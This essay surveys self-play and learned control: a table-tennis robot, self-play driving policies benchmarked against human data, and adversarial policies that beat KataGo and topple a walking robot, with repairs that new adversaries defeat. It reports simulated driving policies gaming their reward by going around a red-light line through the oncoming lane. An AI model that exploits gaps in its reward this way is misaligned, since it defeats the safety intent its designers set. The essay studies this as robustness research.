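The players' remarks are good evidence that Ace was hard for opponents to predict when they first played it. An engineer who could see which skill the program had just drawn would be able to predict it much more easily. Outside a contest, unpredictability can be a drawback, because people working near a fast-moving arm need to know where it will go next. Ace's early opponents wore helmets, pads and glasses until the robot had passed safety checks.

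The direction of a single shot by Ace can be hard to guess, but its play has regular patterns that an opponent can discover and easily exploit. Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both beaten Ace and lost to it, found that it returned complex spin when served complex spin. When Takenaka used a simple "knuckle" serve instead, Ace returned a simpler ball that was easier to attack on the next shot. Takenaka thought this was the main reason for winning.

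Dürr acknowledges that professionals are "very good at adapting to their opponent and finding weaknesses", and says that the team is working on this. All eight professionals in the 2026 table were new to Ace when they first played it, so their results mostly measure how it performs before opponents have studied it. The scores are mixed on whether players do better with experience. If the matches are listed in the order they were played, Ryuzaki lost his first 11–3, 11–2 and won the next two, Ono won by a larger margin each time, and Igarashi won first and then lost. Shiomi, the only one of the eight to return on another day, lost three of four matches in February and both in March, though the team may have improved Ace in the three weeks between.

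## Learning to drive in traffic without human driving data

Ace won partly because its opponents had trouble guessing where it would hit the ball. A car that other drivers couldn't predict would be dangerous, because road users avoid each other largely by correctly guessing what the others are about to do. Also, only one player can win a match, while nearly everyone in traffic can arrive if they agree on who goes first.

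Even so, a policy can learn to drive surprisingly well without human driving data. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained at Apple entirely by self-play, in which every other road user was a copy of the learner. The policy beat the best earlier results on three driving benchmarks. When copies of it shared simulated roads, they averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

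### A town full of copies

Apple's simulator, Gigaflow, stores each road user as a rectangle with a position, heading and speed, and each lane as a chain of four-sided tiles a metre long. Because it uses these simple shapes and renders no images, it can run 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. Every road user starts at a random place and has to reach a random goal, often through a few waypoints. Traffic situations such as merges, crowded roundabouts and gridlock arise from many cars trying to get through the same place, and none are scripted.

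The roads come from eight maps with 136 kilometres of lanes in total. The team stretched, skewed and mirrored these maps to make 128 variants. A single policy controls every road user. For each one, it receives the nearby lanes and road edges, the traffic lights, the route, and the positions, sizes and speeds of up to 20 others, but not where the others are going. Every 0.3 seconds it picks one of 12 actions, each a change in forward and sideways acceleration.

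Training uses PPO, the algorithm also used to train the racing drone Swift. One run covers a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion kilometres, in less than ten days. At Apple's estimate of under $5 per million kilometres, a run costs less than $8,000.

Most of those steps contribute almost nothing to learning. A car going straight along an empty street collects very nearly the reward that the critic predicted, so the update is close to zero. The team therefore discards every step whose advantage $\hat A_t$, the gap between outcome and prediction, is very small:

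$$|\hat A_t| < 0.01\,\bar A_{\max}$$

where $\bar A_{\max}$ is a running average of the largest advantage in each batch. This removes about 80% of the steps and more than doubles the speed of training. Some skills still came late. In a test where an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one, cars in the far lane merged unreliably after 3 million kilometres of training and always succeeded after 90 million.

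### One network, many driving styles

Sony added other opponents because copies of GT Sophy made poor practice partners. Apple gave each copy a different reward instead. The reward has nine terms, of which these matter most for safety:

| Event | Reward | Range of the weight $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or goal | +1 | fixed |
| Collision at speed $v$ (m/s) | $-(\alpha + 0.1v)$ | 0 to 3 |
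| Leaving the road | $-\alpha$ | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing the line at a red light | $-\alpha$ | 0 to 1 |

At the start of each run, the computer draws new weights for every road user. The policy receives the weights $c$ of the road user it is controlling, so it learns a family of driving styles, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, c)$. It doesn't receive the other road users' weights, so it must handle cars that may or may not stop.

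Suppose a car has one goal left and is waiting at an empty junction where the light will stay red for ten seconds. The discount factor is 0.999 per step and ten seconds is about 33 steps, so waiting multiplies the value of the goal by 0.999³³, or 0.967. Ignoring a small reward for keeping moving, the car loses 0.033 by waiting. It therefore does better to drive through if its red-light weight is 0.01, but to wait if the weight is 0.5. More cars would do better to run a longer light, so the team capped red lights at ten seconds.

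The team also deliberately included some bad drivers. Up to 5% occasionally receive no information about other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments.

Random weights don't guarantee that the cars will behave differently. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, checked this with a similar reward on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run a self-play policy in a real car. They found that the collision weight, at least, did affect behaviour, since pairs of cars whose collision weights were both in the lowest tenth of the range made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of the collisions.

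Once training is over, an engineer can choose the weights and get a cautious driver or a reckless one from the same network.

### Three benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on three public benchmarks, without training it on the recordings that two of them supply.

| Benchmark | Apple's policy | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
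| Waymax | 99.16 | 94.3 |

CARLA's routes run one to three kilometres through simulated towns, with staged hazards such as a pedestrian darting into the road. Scenes in nuPlan and Waymax come from recordings of real streets and last 8 to 14 seconds. Waymax has no official overall score, so Apple calculated one by multiplying the share of scenes in which the car neither collided nor left the road by a measure of progress.

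These are strong results for a single policy, because the benchmarks use different criteria for good driving. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan ignores red lights and rewards progress. The real streets in the other two benchmarks were new to the policy, but CARLA's roads were not, because Apple had made its training maps by distorting CARLA's.

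The benchmarks are also a weaker test of driving among people than they first appear. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that their policy drove amidst recorded human drivers. In the versions they ran, the other cars start where real cars were, but a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model then sets their speed:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

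Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, $s^*$ the safe gap and $a$ the acceleration limit. At half its target speed and twice the safe gap, a car accelerates at 1 − 0.06 − 0.25 = 0.69 of the limit. The car follows a fixed path and slows for whatever is ahead. It can't edge forward to claim a gap or hang back to let another car in.

On Waymax's measure, the human drivers' recordings score at most 99.07, slightly less than the policy. Errors in the recordings make this result less striking. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and about 78 of those collisions were in scenes that began with the car already overlapping something, usually a pedestrian. Similar errors probably account for much of the humans' shortfall too. The team watched all 187 collisions and judged that the policy could have avoided five.

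### Three million kilometres between incidents

For the long test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put 50 road users on a map. On average, each drove more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before hitting anything or leaving the road. For comparison, they cite human averages of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash across the United States and 24,800 kilometres per crash for ride-hail drivers in San Francisco.

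The human figures differ by a factor of 33, depending on the roads and on what counts as a crash. The comparison is unfair to the policy in one respect, because the simulator counted every touch, while the police hear about only some. Otherwise, the test was easier than real driving. The team set the weights of all 50 road users for safe driving, removed the random disturbances from the cars' movements, used ordinary traffic lights instead of the erratic ones from training, and told the policy that every vehicle was 10 centimetres bigger on each side than it was. No car could exceed 72 km/h, and no simulated driver was drunk, lost or looking at a phone.

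The result shows that the policy is extremely consistent. Much less careful training would have left rare faults that 50 copies would run into within 3 million kilometres. But the result only measures how well the policy drives among copies of itself.

### Why copies agree with each other and not with people

Self-play can also leave a driving policy unprepared for people in a way that doesn't arise in chess. Suppose two cars meet in a narrow street and each can move to its left or its right. They pass if both move right or both move left, but crash if one moves right and the other moves left. Self-play can settle on either rule and get a perfect score, even if human drivers use the other one.

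Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) made this argument in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* and measured the effect. They trained a policy by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and no other reward. It collided 8.9% of the time in new scenes where copies of it controlled every car, and 27.3% of the time in scenes where the other cars replayed recorded human driving. Some of that difference arises because a replayed car can't swerve or brake to avoid anyone. Cornelisse and Vinitsky also suggest that copies can drive much closer together than people would find comfortable, because each reacts exactly as the others would.

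Apple's reward encourages cars to follow the most obvious convention, driving in the lane's direction, but it can't easily cover every convention. At a junction, drivers expect a car on the main road to keep going and a car behind a give-way line to wait. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 of these encounters between two copies of their policy, timed so that the cars would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the one on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. When the researchers hid the give-way line from the policy, only one of the 63 outcomes changed, so there is no sign that the policy was using the line.

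The researchers deliberately left out a penalty for crossing give-way lines, because a driver only has to stop there if somebody is coming. They wanted to reward giving way correctly, but had not found a general rule for deciding whether a car had done so. Any driving instructor can recognise when a car has given way correctly, so examples from people would be much easier to supply here than a reward.

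The policy also drove competently but unlike a human at pedestrian crossings. When a pedestrian was walking over one, it passed behind them 71% of the time, stopped 14% of the time and drove across in front of them 15% of the time. Passing close behind a walking person is efficient and, for a copy of the policy with exact measurements, perhaps safe, though it might not feel safe to the pedestrian.

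At red lights, the policy sometimes exploited the reward. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a red line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars went around it through the oncoming lane. This explained 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers examined. A safety filter could forbid this manoeuvre outright instead of leaving it to the reward. Most of the other violations occurred because the two simulators defined running a red light differently.

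On CARLA, the Tartu group's better network in traffic had an average driving score of about 23, against 94.7 for Apple's policy, although it hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely. It was also a tenth of the size and had trained on 57 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Apple's. Sisask and colleagues therefore can't say which of its faults more training would remove. Apple's policy ran very few red lights with what seems to have been a similar reward, so scale may fix some of these faults. Scale alone seems less likely to teach a policy that drives among copies of itself which car a human would expect to wait.

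Pedestrians are another problem in self-play. Gigaflow in effect models them as very small cars, with the same steering equations as a lorry. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, still without demonstrations, but gives each type its own rewards, goals and way of moving.

### Human driving first, rewards second

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the robotaxi company Waymo and its collaborators, instead started with human driving and added rewards. Recordings of people driving are full of their conventions, so a controller trained to copy them learns those conventions without anyone having to write them down. But the recordings lack emergencies, as with the copied kart driver.

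The data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The team worked out the labels, meaning the steering and acceleration at each moment, from the cars' recorded movements. The training objective simply adds the two methods together:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

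The first term is the usual reinforcement learning objective. The second is behaviour cloning on the recorded data $\mathcal{D}$, weighted by $\lambda$. Both terms guide the policy in situations the recordings cover, but only the reward guides it in other situations.

Because the recordings supply the driving style, the reward can be simple. If $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, the collision term is $\min(d - 1,\, 0)$. A car 40 centimetres from the nearest vehicle gets −0.6, and a car more than a metre away gets 0. A similar term covers the edge of the road, and no term rewards progress.

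Lu and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick out the segments most likely to cause a collision or near miss, then used the hardest 10% for training. In the results below, a failure is any collision or departure from the road.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
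| Imitation practised in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Rewards only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation plus rewards | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

Adding rewards to imitation cut failures on the hardest scenes by 38% compared with the best method that used imitation alone. Over all scenes, it made no clear difference to the failure rate, and the car covered about 9% less ground. Some of the gain may therefore come from more cautious driving. In a smaller experiment, a modest reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little harm to safety, which suggests that the trade-off between safety and progress wasn't fixed.

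The failure counts are rough because the other cars replayed their recordings regardless of what the tested car did. Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of failures by cause. In 15 of the combined policy's 40 sampled failures, a replayed car drove into the tested car after the policy had departed from what the human did. The same happened in 6 of the 40 sampled failures for pure imitation. A policy that stays close to the recording will look safer in this kind of test than one that finds a different but good way through.

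Training with rewards alone gave the worst results over all scenes, and produced swerving and abrupt acceleration. The experiment had a single learner among replayed cars and gave it no reward for getting anywhere, so it is weak evidence against Apple's work three years later, but it does show how much the recordings contributed.

### Half an hour of human driving

More recent work reverses Waymo's proportions. The policy learns mostly by self-play, and a small amount of human driving keeps it near the conventions that people use. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first train a behaviour-cloning policy $\tau$ on 30 minutes of recordings. They then train a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for straying from the clone:

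$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \tau(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\Big]$$

Training minimizes this quantity. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. If the clone brakes 90% of the time in some situation and otherwise holds its speed, the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is about 0.37 for a policy that brakes half the time and 1.76 for one that brakes only 10% of the time. The penalty is therefore largest for a policy that almost never does what people usually do. It is calculated in the states that the policy itself reaches, which avoids the weakness of ordinary cloning.

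Thirty minutes of human data is about 18,000 labelled actions, compared with 20 billion steps of self-play. Cornelisse and Vinitsky used the same amount of human data in 2024 with a much slower simulator, so the two studies give an idea of what the human data and the extra practice each contribute. The figures are collision rates in new scenes.

| Training | Other cars are copies | Other cars replay human driving |
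|---|---|---|
| 2024, self-play only | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| 2024, with 30 minutes of human data | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| 2026, self-play only | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 2026, with 30 minutes of human data | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The two years' tests differ in several ways, including which car the policy controlled, so the drop between them isn't a clean measure of the effect of scale. Human data helped in both years, and in 2026 it helped most with collisions for which the policy was at fault, reducing them from 2.1% to 0.7%. These collisions also became milder. The share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, roughly where the risk of serious injury starts to climb, was almost a quarter without human data and about one in fifty with it.

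However, the policy with human data left the road in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% for the plain policy, and took 6.4 seconds on average to finish, compared with 3.8. It is debatable whether the slower time is a drawback, because discounted rewards favour arriving as soon as possible, which hardly any human driver tries to do. The plain policy drove very fast and swerved around the replayed cars, while the one with human data kept longer gaps and waited at junctions.

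An imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings had an at-fault rate of 1.6%, worse than self-play with 30 minutes of recordings. The imitation model still scored highest for resemblance to human driving, at 0.755, against 0.725 for self-play with human data and 0.680 for self-play without it.

In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) got a similar improvement by using a large model of human driving as the anchor instead of a small clone, raising realism from 0.710 to 0.741. Nearly all the benefit came from a divergence penalty like the one above. They also tried a simple bonus for actions to which the model assigned high probability, but it did almost nothing, perhaps because there are usually several normal things to do and the bonus favours only the most common one.

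Realism scores are a flawed measure of predictability because they depend on how closely a policy reproduces what one driver did on one day. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the recorded driver turned into a car park, and the policy lost points for driving straight on, which was a sensible choice. The scores also fall within a narrow range. When Apple's team ran an earlier version of the test, a policy that kept every road user stationary scored 0.50, Apple's driving policy scored 0.62, and the human recordings scored 0.72. Researchers could test predictability directly by showing people the first few seconds of an encounter and asking them what the car will do next, or by letting them drive alongside it. These experiments used recordings and formulas instead.

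Self-play may not be essential either. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy trained as the only learning car in mixed traffic with versions that shared the road with copies of themselves. The self-play versions had twice as many training updates but showed no consistent advantage. Cornelisse and colleagues found that policies trained directly against replayed human drivers had the lowest at-fault rate among such drivers, 0.2 to 0.3%, but did worse than policies trained by self-play with human data when sharing the road with copies of themselves. Each method seems to produce a policy suited to the kind of drivers it trained with.

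### Better than a human driver?

These results don't show that a self-play policy drives better than people. Apple's policy is superhuman in the narrow sense that it goes further between incidents than American drivers do between reported crashes, but it drove in simulation and they drove on real roads. The closest thing to a shared test was the set of short Waymax scenes, where the policy and the human drivers performed almost equally well, and errors in the recordings were large enough to obscure the difference.

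The collision rates from the replay tests can't be used as estimates of road crash rates. An at-fault collision in 0.7% of nine-second scenes is about one for every 20 minutes of driving, which would be far too many on a real street. Cornelisse and colleagues caution that performance against replays may not predict performance on the road, which could be better or worse. The collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% on the 200 hardest scenes they could find.

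Apple's policy also doesn't include perception. It receives a list of nearby objects, but a real car would need a system to produce that list from cameras and other sensors, and the list would have gaps and errors. The drone races showed how much can go wrong at this step. Apple worked entirely in simulation. The Tartu group intends to use a real car, but it considers its present collision rates too high for the road and wants to train with hidden objects and faulty detections first.

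Waymo publishes crash records for its robotaxi fleet on public roads. These are much better evidence about safety than any simulator result, because the other drivers are people and the injuries are real. But they reflect the performance of a complete system, including sensors, maps, engineered safeguards, and software that draws on human driving. If such a fleet crashes less often than human drivers, that is very little evidence about whether a policy could have learned to do the same from rewards alone.

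## Strong average play with hidden weaknesses: Go programs and simulated robots

Apple's policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents when driving among copies of itself, none of which was trying to cause a crash. That average describes ordinary conditions and doesn't limit how badly the policy could do in the worst ones. Several research groups have searched for such conditions and found that policies with excellent averages, including a superhuman Go program, could lose almost every time to the right opponent.

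### Two scores for the same policy

Let $V(\pi, \mu)$ be the average result that policy $\pi$ gets in situation $\mu$, which could be an opponent, a starting position or a series of pushes. One can then score the policy in two ways:

$$V_{\text{average}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim D}\big[V(\pi,\mu)\big] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{\mu \in M} V(\pi,\mu)$$

The average is over $D$, the mix of situations that ordinarily come up, while the worst case is over $M$, the set of all situations the rules allow, however rare.

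Suppose a policy wins every game except those that reach one odd kind of position, from which it loses 99 times in 100. If one ordinary game in 1,000 reaches such a position, the policy wins 99.9% of ordinary games. But an opponent who knows about the position and can steer 95% of games into it will win 94% of the time. A test of 1,000 ordinary games would have a 37% chance of showing no losses. Training also gives little reward for fixing the fault, since that would raise the average win rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

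Game theorists use a closely related measure called exploitability, which is how much a perfectly chosen opponent could gain against a strategy. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes it exactly for games that are small enough, because scores against a fixed set of opponents can favour brittle programs that merely exploit those opponents' quirks. Nobody can compute it for Go, which has roughly $10^{172}$ positions, so researchers instead train an opponent to beat one policy. If the opponent wins, its gain is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, but researchers learn much less from a loss because a better search might have found a winning opponent.

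### The blocker that never stood up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents to beat simulated two-legged robots. Other researchers had trained the robots in pairs by self-play, each against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze one robot's policy and used PPO to train a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. A frozen opponent is part of the environment, so this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The new opponent, called an adversarial policy or adversary, received a reward only at the end of each game, for winning.

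In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker lay contorted on the ground the whole time, and the runner fell over without touching it.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against a runner that couldn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The second column of results comes from a control in which Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a constant. This made the runner worse against a normal blocker, as expected, but nearly unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary was therefore winning through what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. Strange behaviour alone doesn't explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

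The attack did not work everywhere. In a sumo game, where a wrestler who falls over loses immediately, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. It beat one opponent 88% of the time but did worse than normal wrestlers against two others. The attack was weaker still when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the fact that 15 numbers, instead of 24, describe a four-legged opponent's joints, though four-legged robots are presumably also harder to topple.

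Retraining the runner against a mixture of normal and adversarial blockers cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, then won at least as often as the first one had, by lying where the runner would trip over it.

These robots were not very good at their games, so one could hope that the problem would disappear with greater skill.

### A superhuman program that loses to a poor player

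In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture groups of the other's stones. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search examines possible continuations.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo. An adversary could check how KataGo's network would play in any position but had no access to its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn little, so the researchers started with early, weak versions of the program. They moved to stronger versions as the adversary improved, then gradually increased KataGo's search.

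The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game. A hand-written rule about passing stopped this completely. The team then attacked the version with the rule and found a deeper weakness. KataGo badly misjudged the safety of certain large groups of stones that form a ring. The new adversary also beat KataGo without the rule:

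| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helped, but it was not a reliable defence.

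The adversary played Go poorly enough that human amateurs beat it, although it beat KataGo, a program that beats professionals. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and letting it examine more than 600 positions per move did not make it win more often. In the games KataGo lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before.

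A Go expert on the team also learned to exploit the weakness by studying the adversary's games, and then won, without a computer's help, more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Many strong players had practised with KataGo since 2019, apparently without finding the weakness.

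In theory, self-play should prevent such weaknesses, because idealised versions provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training stops well short of that, and it only covers the positions that copies of the program reach when playing each other. GT Sophy's training had the same kind of gap, which early braking exposed. Self-play probably seldom tested KataGo on rings.

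### Repairs that hold until somebody attacks again

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against repaired versions. It then won 47% of games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different form of the attack.

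Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on the dangerous positions. The versions they tested, from December 2023 and May 2024, had done more than twice as much of this training as the May 2023 version. The second was nine rounds of alternating defence and attack, in which they trained the program against the newest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the result. The third was a different network design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and this seemed a plausible reason for misjudging large rings. They therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

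Each repaired program lost many games to an adversary newly trained against it, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Repaired program | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer | 78% |

The first figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the non-profit where much of this work took place. The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table is not a ranking of the repairs, and KataGo did not necessarily get worse between December and May.

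After nine rounds of repairs, the program lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had already faced. One new adversary won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The program can easily be defended against a known attack, but it is hard to cover the next variation, even though humans see the variations as nearly the same and handle them equally easily. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of weakness in the December 2023 program. An attack exploiting it won 91% of games at 512 positions per move but worked less well against deeper search.

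The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause, but it doesn't quite show that network design is irrelevant. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer designs and reduced the attack's success from 70% to 24% on a set of 24 games from Wang and colleagues. That is a sizeable improvement against old attacks. But every other repair looked good until somebody trained a new adversary against it, and nobody did that for the combined network.

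By 2026 the known forms of the attack had apparently stopped working. In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse, who said that the ring attack now fails against KataGo because its developers trained it on the positions it got wrong. Morse also believes that many other weaknesses exist, most of them harder for people to understand. This fits the earlier pattern well, but it is one expert's judgement, not a test with a new adversary.

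### The series that Shin Jin-seo won

Wang and colleagues' expert used the ring weakness to beat KataGo years before Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, faced it in a series that ended on 21 July 2026. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, published on 5 September, described Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, which is wrong if taken literally.

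Shin also had a two-stone handicap, meaning two black stones were on the board before KataGo's first move (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). The handicap was worth roughly 18 points, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Shin resigned the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5.

At the start of the deciding game, KataGo-style analysis gave Shin a 99% chance of winning. That estimate is a poor forecast for a human because it comes from a program trained on games between players of its own strength. Shin had put the chance of beating KataGo at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026). In International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he says that beating such a program in an even game is currently impossible.

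Morse told Lantz that the known weakness played no part "at all" in the wins. Shin won through ordinary skill and a lot of preparation. In the second game KataGo chose a very complicated opening sequence in one corner. Shin had memorised the correct replies and played more than 50 moves of it without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board and left less of it where he could get into trouble. Morse also thinks KataGo's organisers had left its handicap mode off. In that mode KataGo plays more aggressively, on the assumption that its opponent can't see as far ahead.

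The series therefore suggests that KataGo, at least with these settings, is around two stones stronger than the best human in normal play. Three games can't settle it, and Shin was not confident of winning consistently on the same terms. The series is weak evidence about KataGo's worst case, since an expert who knew the weakness could beat an unrepaired version while giving it nine stones.

### Small pushes that topple a walking robot

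Playing Go is very different from keeping a machine balanced. The closest evidence about physical control comes from *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, in which Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for disturbances that would make a four-legged robot called ANYmal fall.

Shi and colleagues began with a simple learned controller that made a simulated robot walk forward on flat ground. The usual way to test such a controller is to push the robot at random. They tried four standard versions of this test, including one that always pushed as hard as allowed, up to 100 newtons along each axis, and saw no falls in 1,000 trials. An adversary with the same force limit made the robot fall every time.

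Both results can be true because a clean record in 1,000 trials leaves plenty of room. A robot that fell in three out of every 1,000 random trials would still have about a 5% chance of passing. More importantly, the dangerous sequences may be so specific that random pushes practically never produce them. The adversary watches how the robot is moving and chooses each push accordingly. Its training maximises

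$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r_t^{\text{aux}}\big)\Big] \;-\; \lambda \prod_i \lVert\theta_i\rVert_\infty$$

The adversary loses a point for every step on which the robot hasn't failed. The term $r_t^{\text{aux}}$ gives it partial credit for tilting the robot, shaking it or overloading its joints. In the last term, $\theta_i$ is the set of weights in layer $i$ of the adversary's network, and penalising large weights keeps the disturbances smooth. Without this term, the adversary tended to switch between extremes, which real sensor errors and pushes seldom do. Shi and colleagues also tried reversing the robot's own reward, but this taught the adversary to make the robot walk badly rather than fall.

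People rarely found the weakness. A hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the simulated robot using joysticks, and three succeeded. Their successful attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary that had similar information and could change its pushes only five times a second.

The harder target was a controller that rarely fails in the field and had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American competition for robots in tunnels and caves. The adversary could alter the robot's speed commands by up to half a metre per second, shift its estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees, and push its feet with up to 15 newtons, about the weight of 1.5 kilograms. Any two of these together could make the robot fall, but one alone was not enough.

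Shi and colleagues then tried the commands and orientation errors on the real robot, on flat ground. It kept walking with errors of up to 2 degrees but lost its balance with errors of up to 3 degrees, and the team stopped the test before it could damage itself. Errors of that size are realistic, since the robot's estimate of its orientation is sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees even on a flat indoor floor. A harmful sequence of them, timed to coincide with awkward commands, is much less likely to occur by accident, and the experiment did not measure how often one would occur on a working robot.

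Domain randomisation, which the Delft drone team relied on, helped only partly. A simple controller trained with random pushes withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but an adversary could still topple it. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports a similar gap between random and targeted interference in small games, mostly simplified forms of poker. An adversary removed some of the moves available to a program trained by self-play. This was 2.2 times as effective as removing moves at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531. Further training did not restore the programs' play.

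The walking robot's controller was easier to fix than KataGo, possibly because tight limits on the disturbances leave an adversary far fewer options than a whole game of Go does. Shi and colleagues retrained the competition controller with an adversary in 5% of the simulated runs and random disturbances in the rest. A newly trained adversary then failed to topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and the controller followed speed commands about as accurately as before.

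This is good news, but it depends on which disturbances the search covers. In an earlier experiment, Shi and colleagues limited the search to pushes towards one side, retrained the simple controller against them, and then allowed pushes towards both sides. The robot fell again, mostly when pushed in the direction it had not practised. A failed search also can't prove that no harmful disturbance exists. That would take a mathematical argument covering every possible disturbance.

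### People have blind spots too

Morse considers these attacks rather unfair, arguing that Shin Jin-seo would also make mistakes if somebody hunted for them, and that KataGo is just a very good player with faults. The same could be said of drivers, who fall asleep and misjudge motorcycles, and of conventional controllers, which have rare failures and sometimes common ones, as in the Zurich drone tests.

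The reply is strong. Researchers have searched very hard for weaknesses in programs but hardly at all for equivalent weaknesses in people, because nobody can make a fixed copy of Shin and play millions of games against it. Shi and colleagues attacked only learned controllers, so their results don't show that a conventional walking controller would have stayed upright.

KataGo's fault still differs from a human one in several ways. Tseng and colleagues ask only that a program avoid game-losing blunders that a human would not make, and KataGo fails this test. A novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, while KataGo trained on such positions for more than a year and still lost to variations of the attack. People also adapt during a match, as some of Ace's first-time opponents may have begun to do, whereas a frozen policy keeps making the same mistake. A weakness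 found in one robot is also present in every other robot that runs the same policy.

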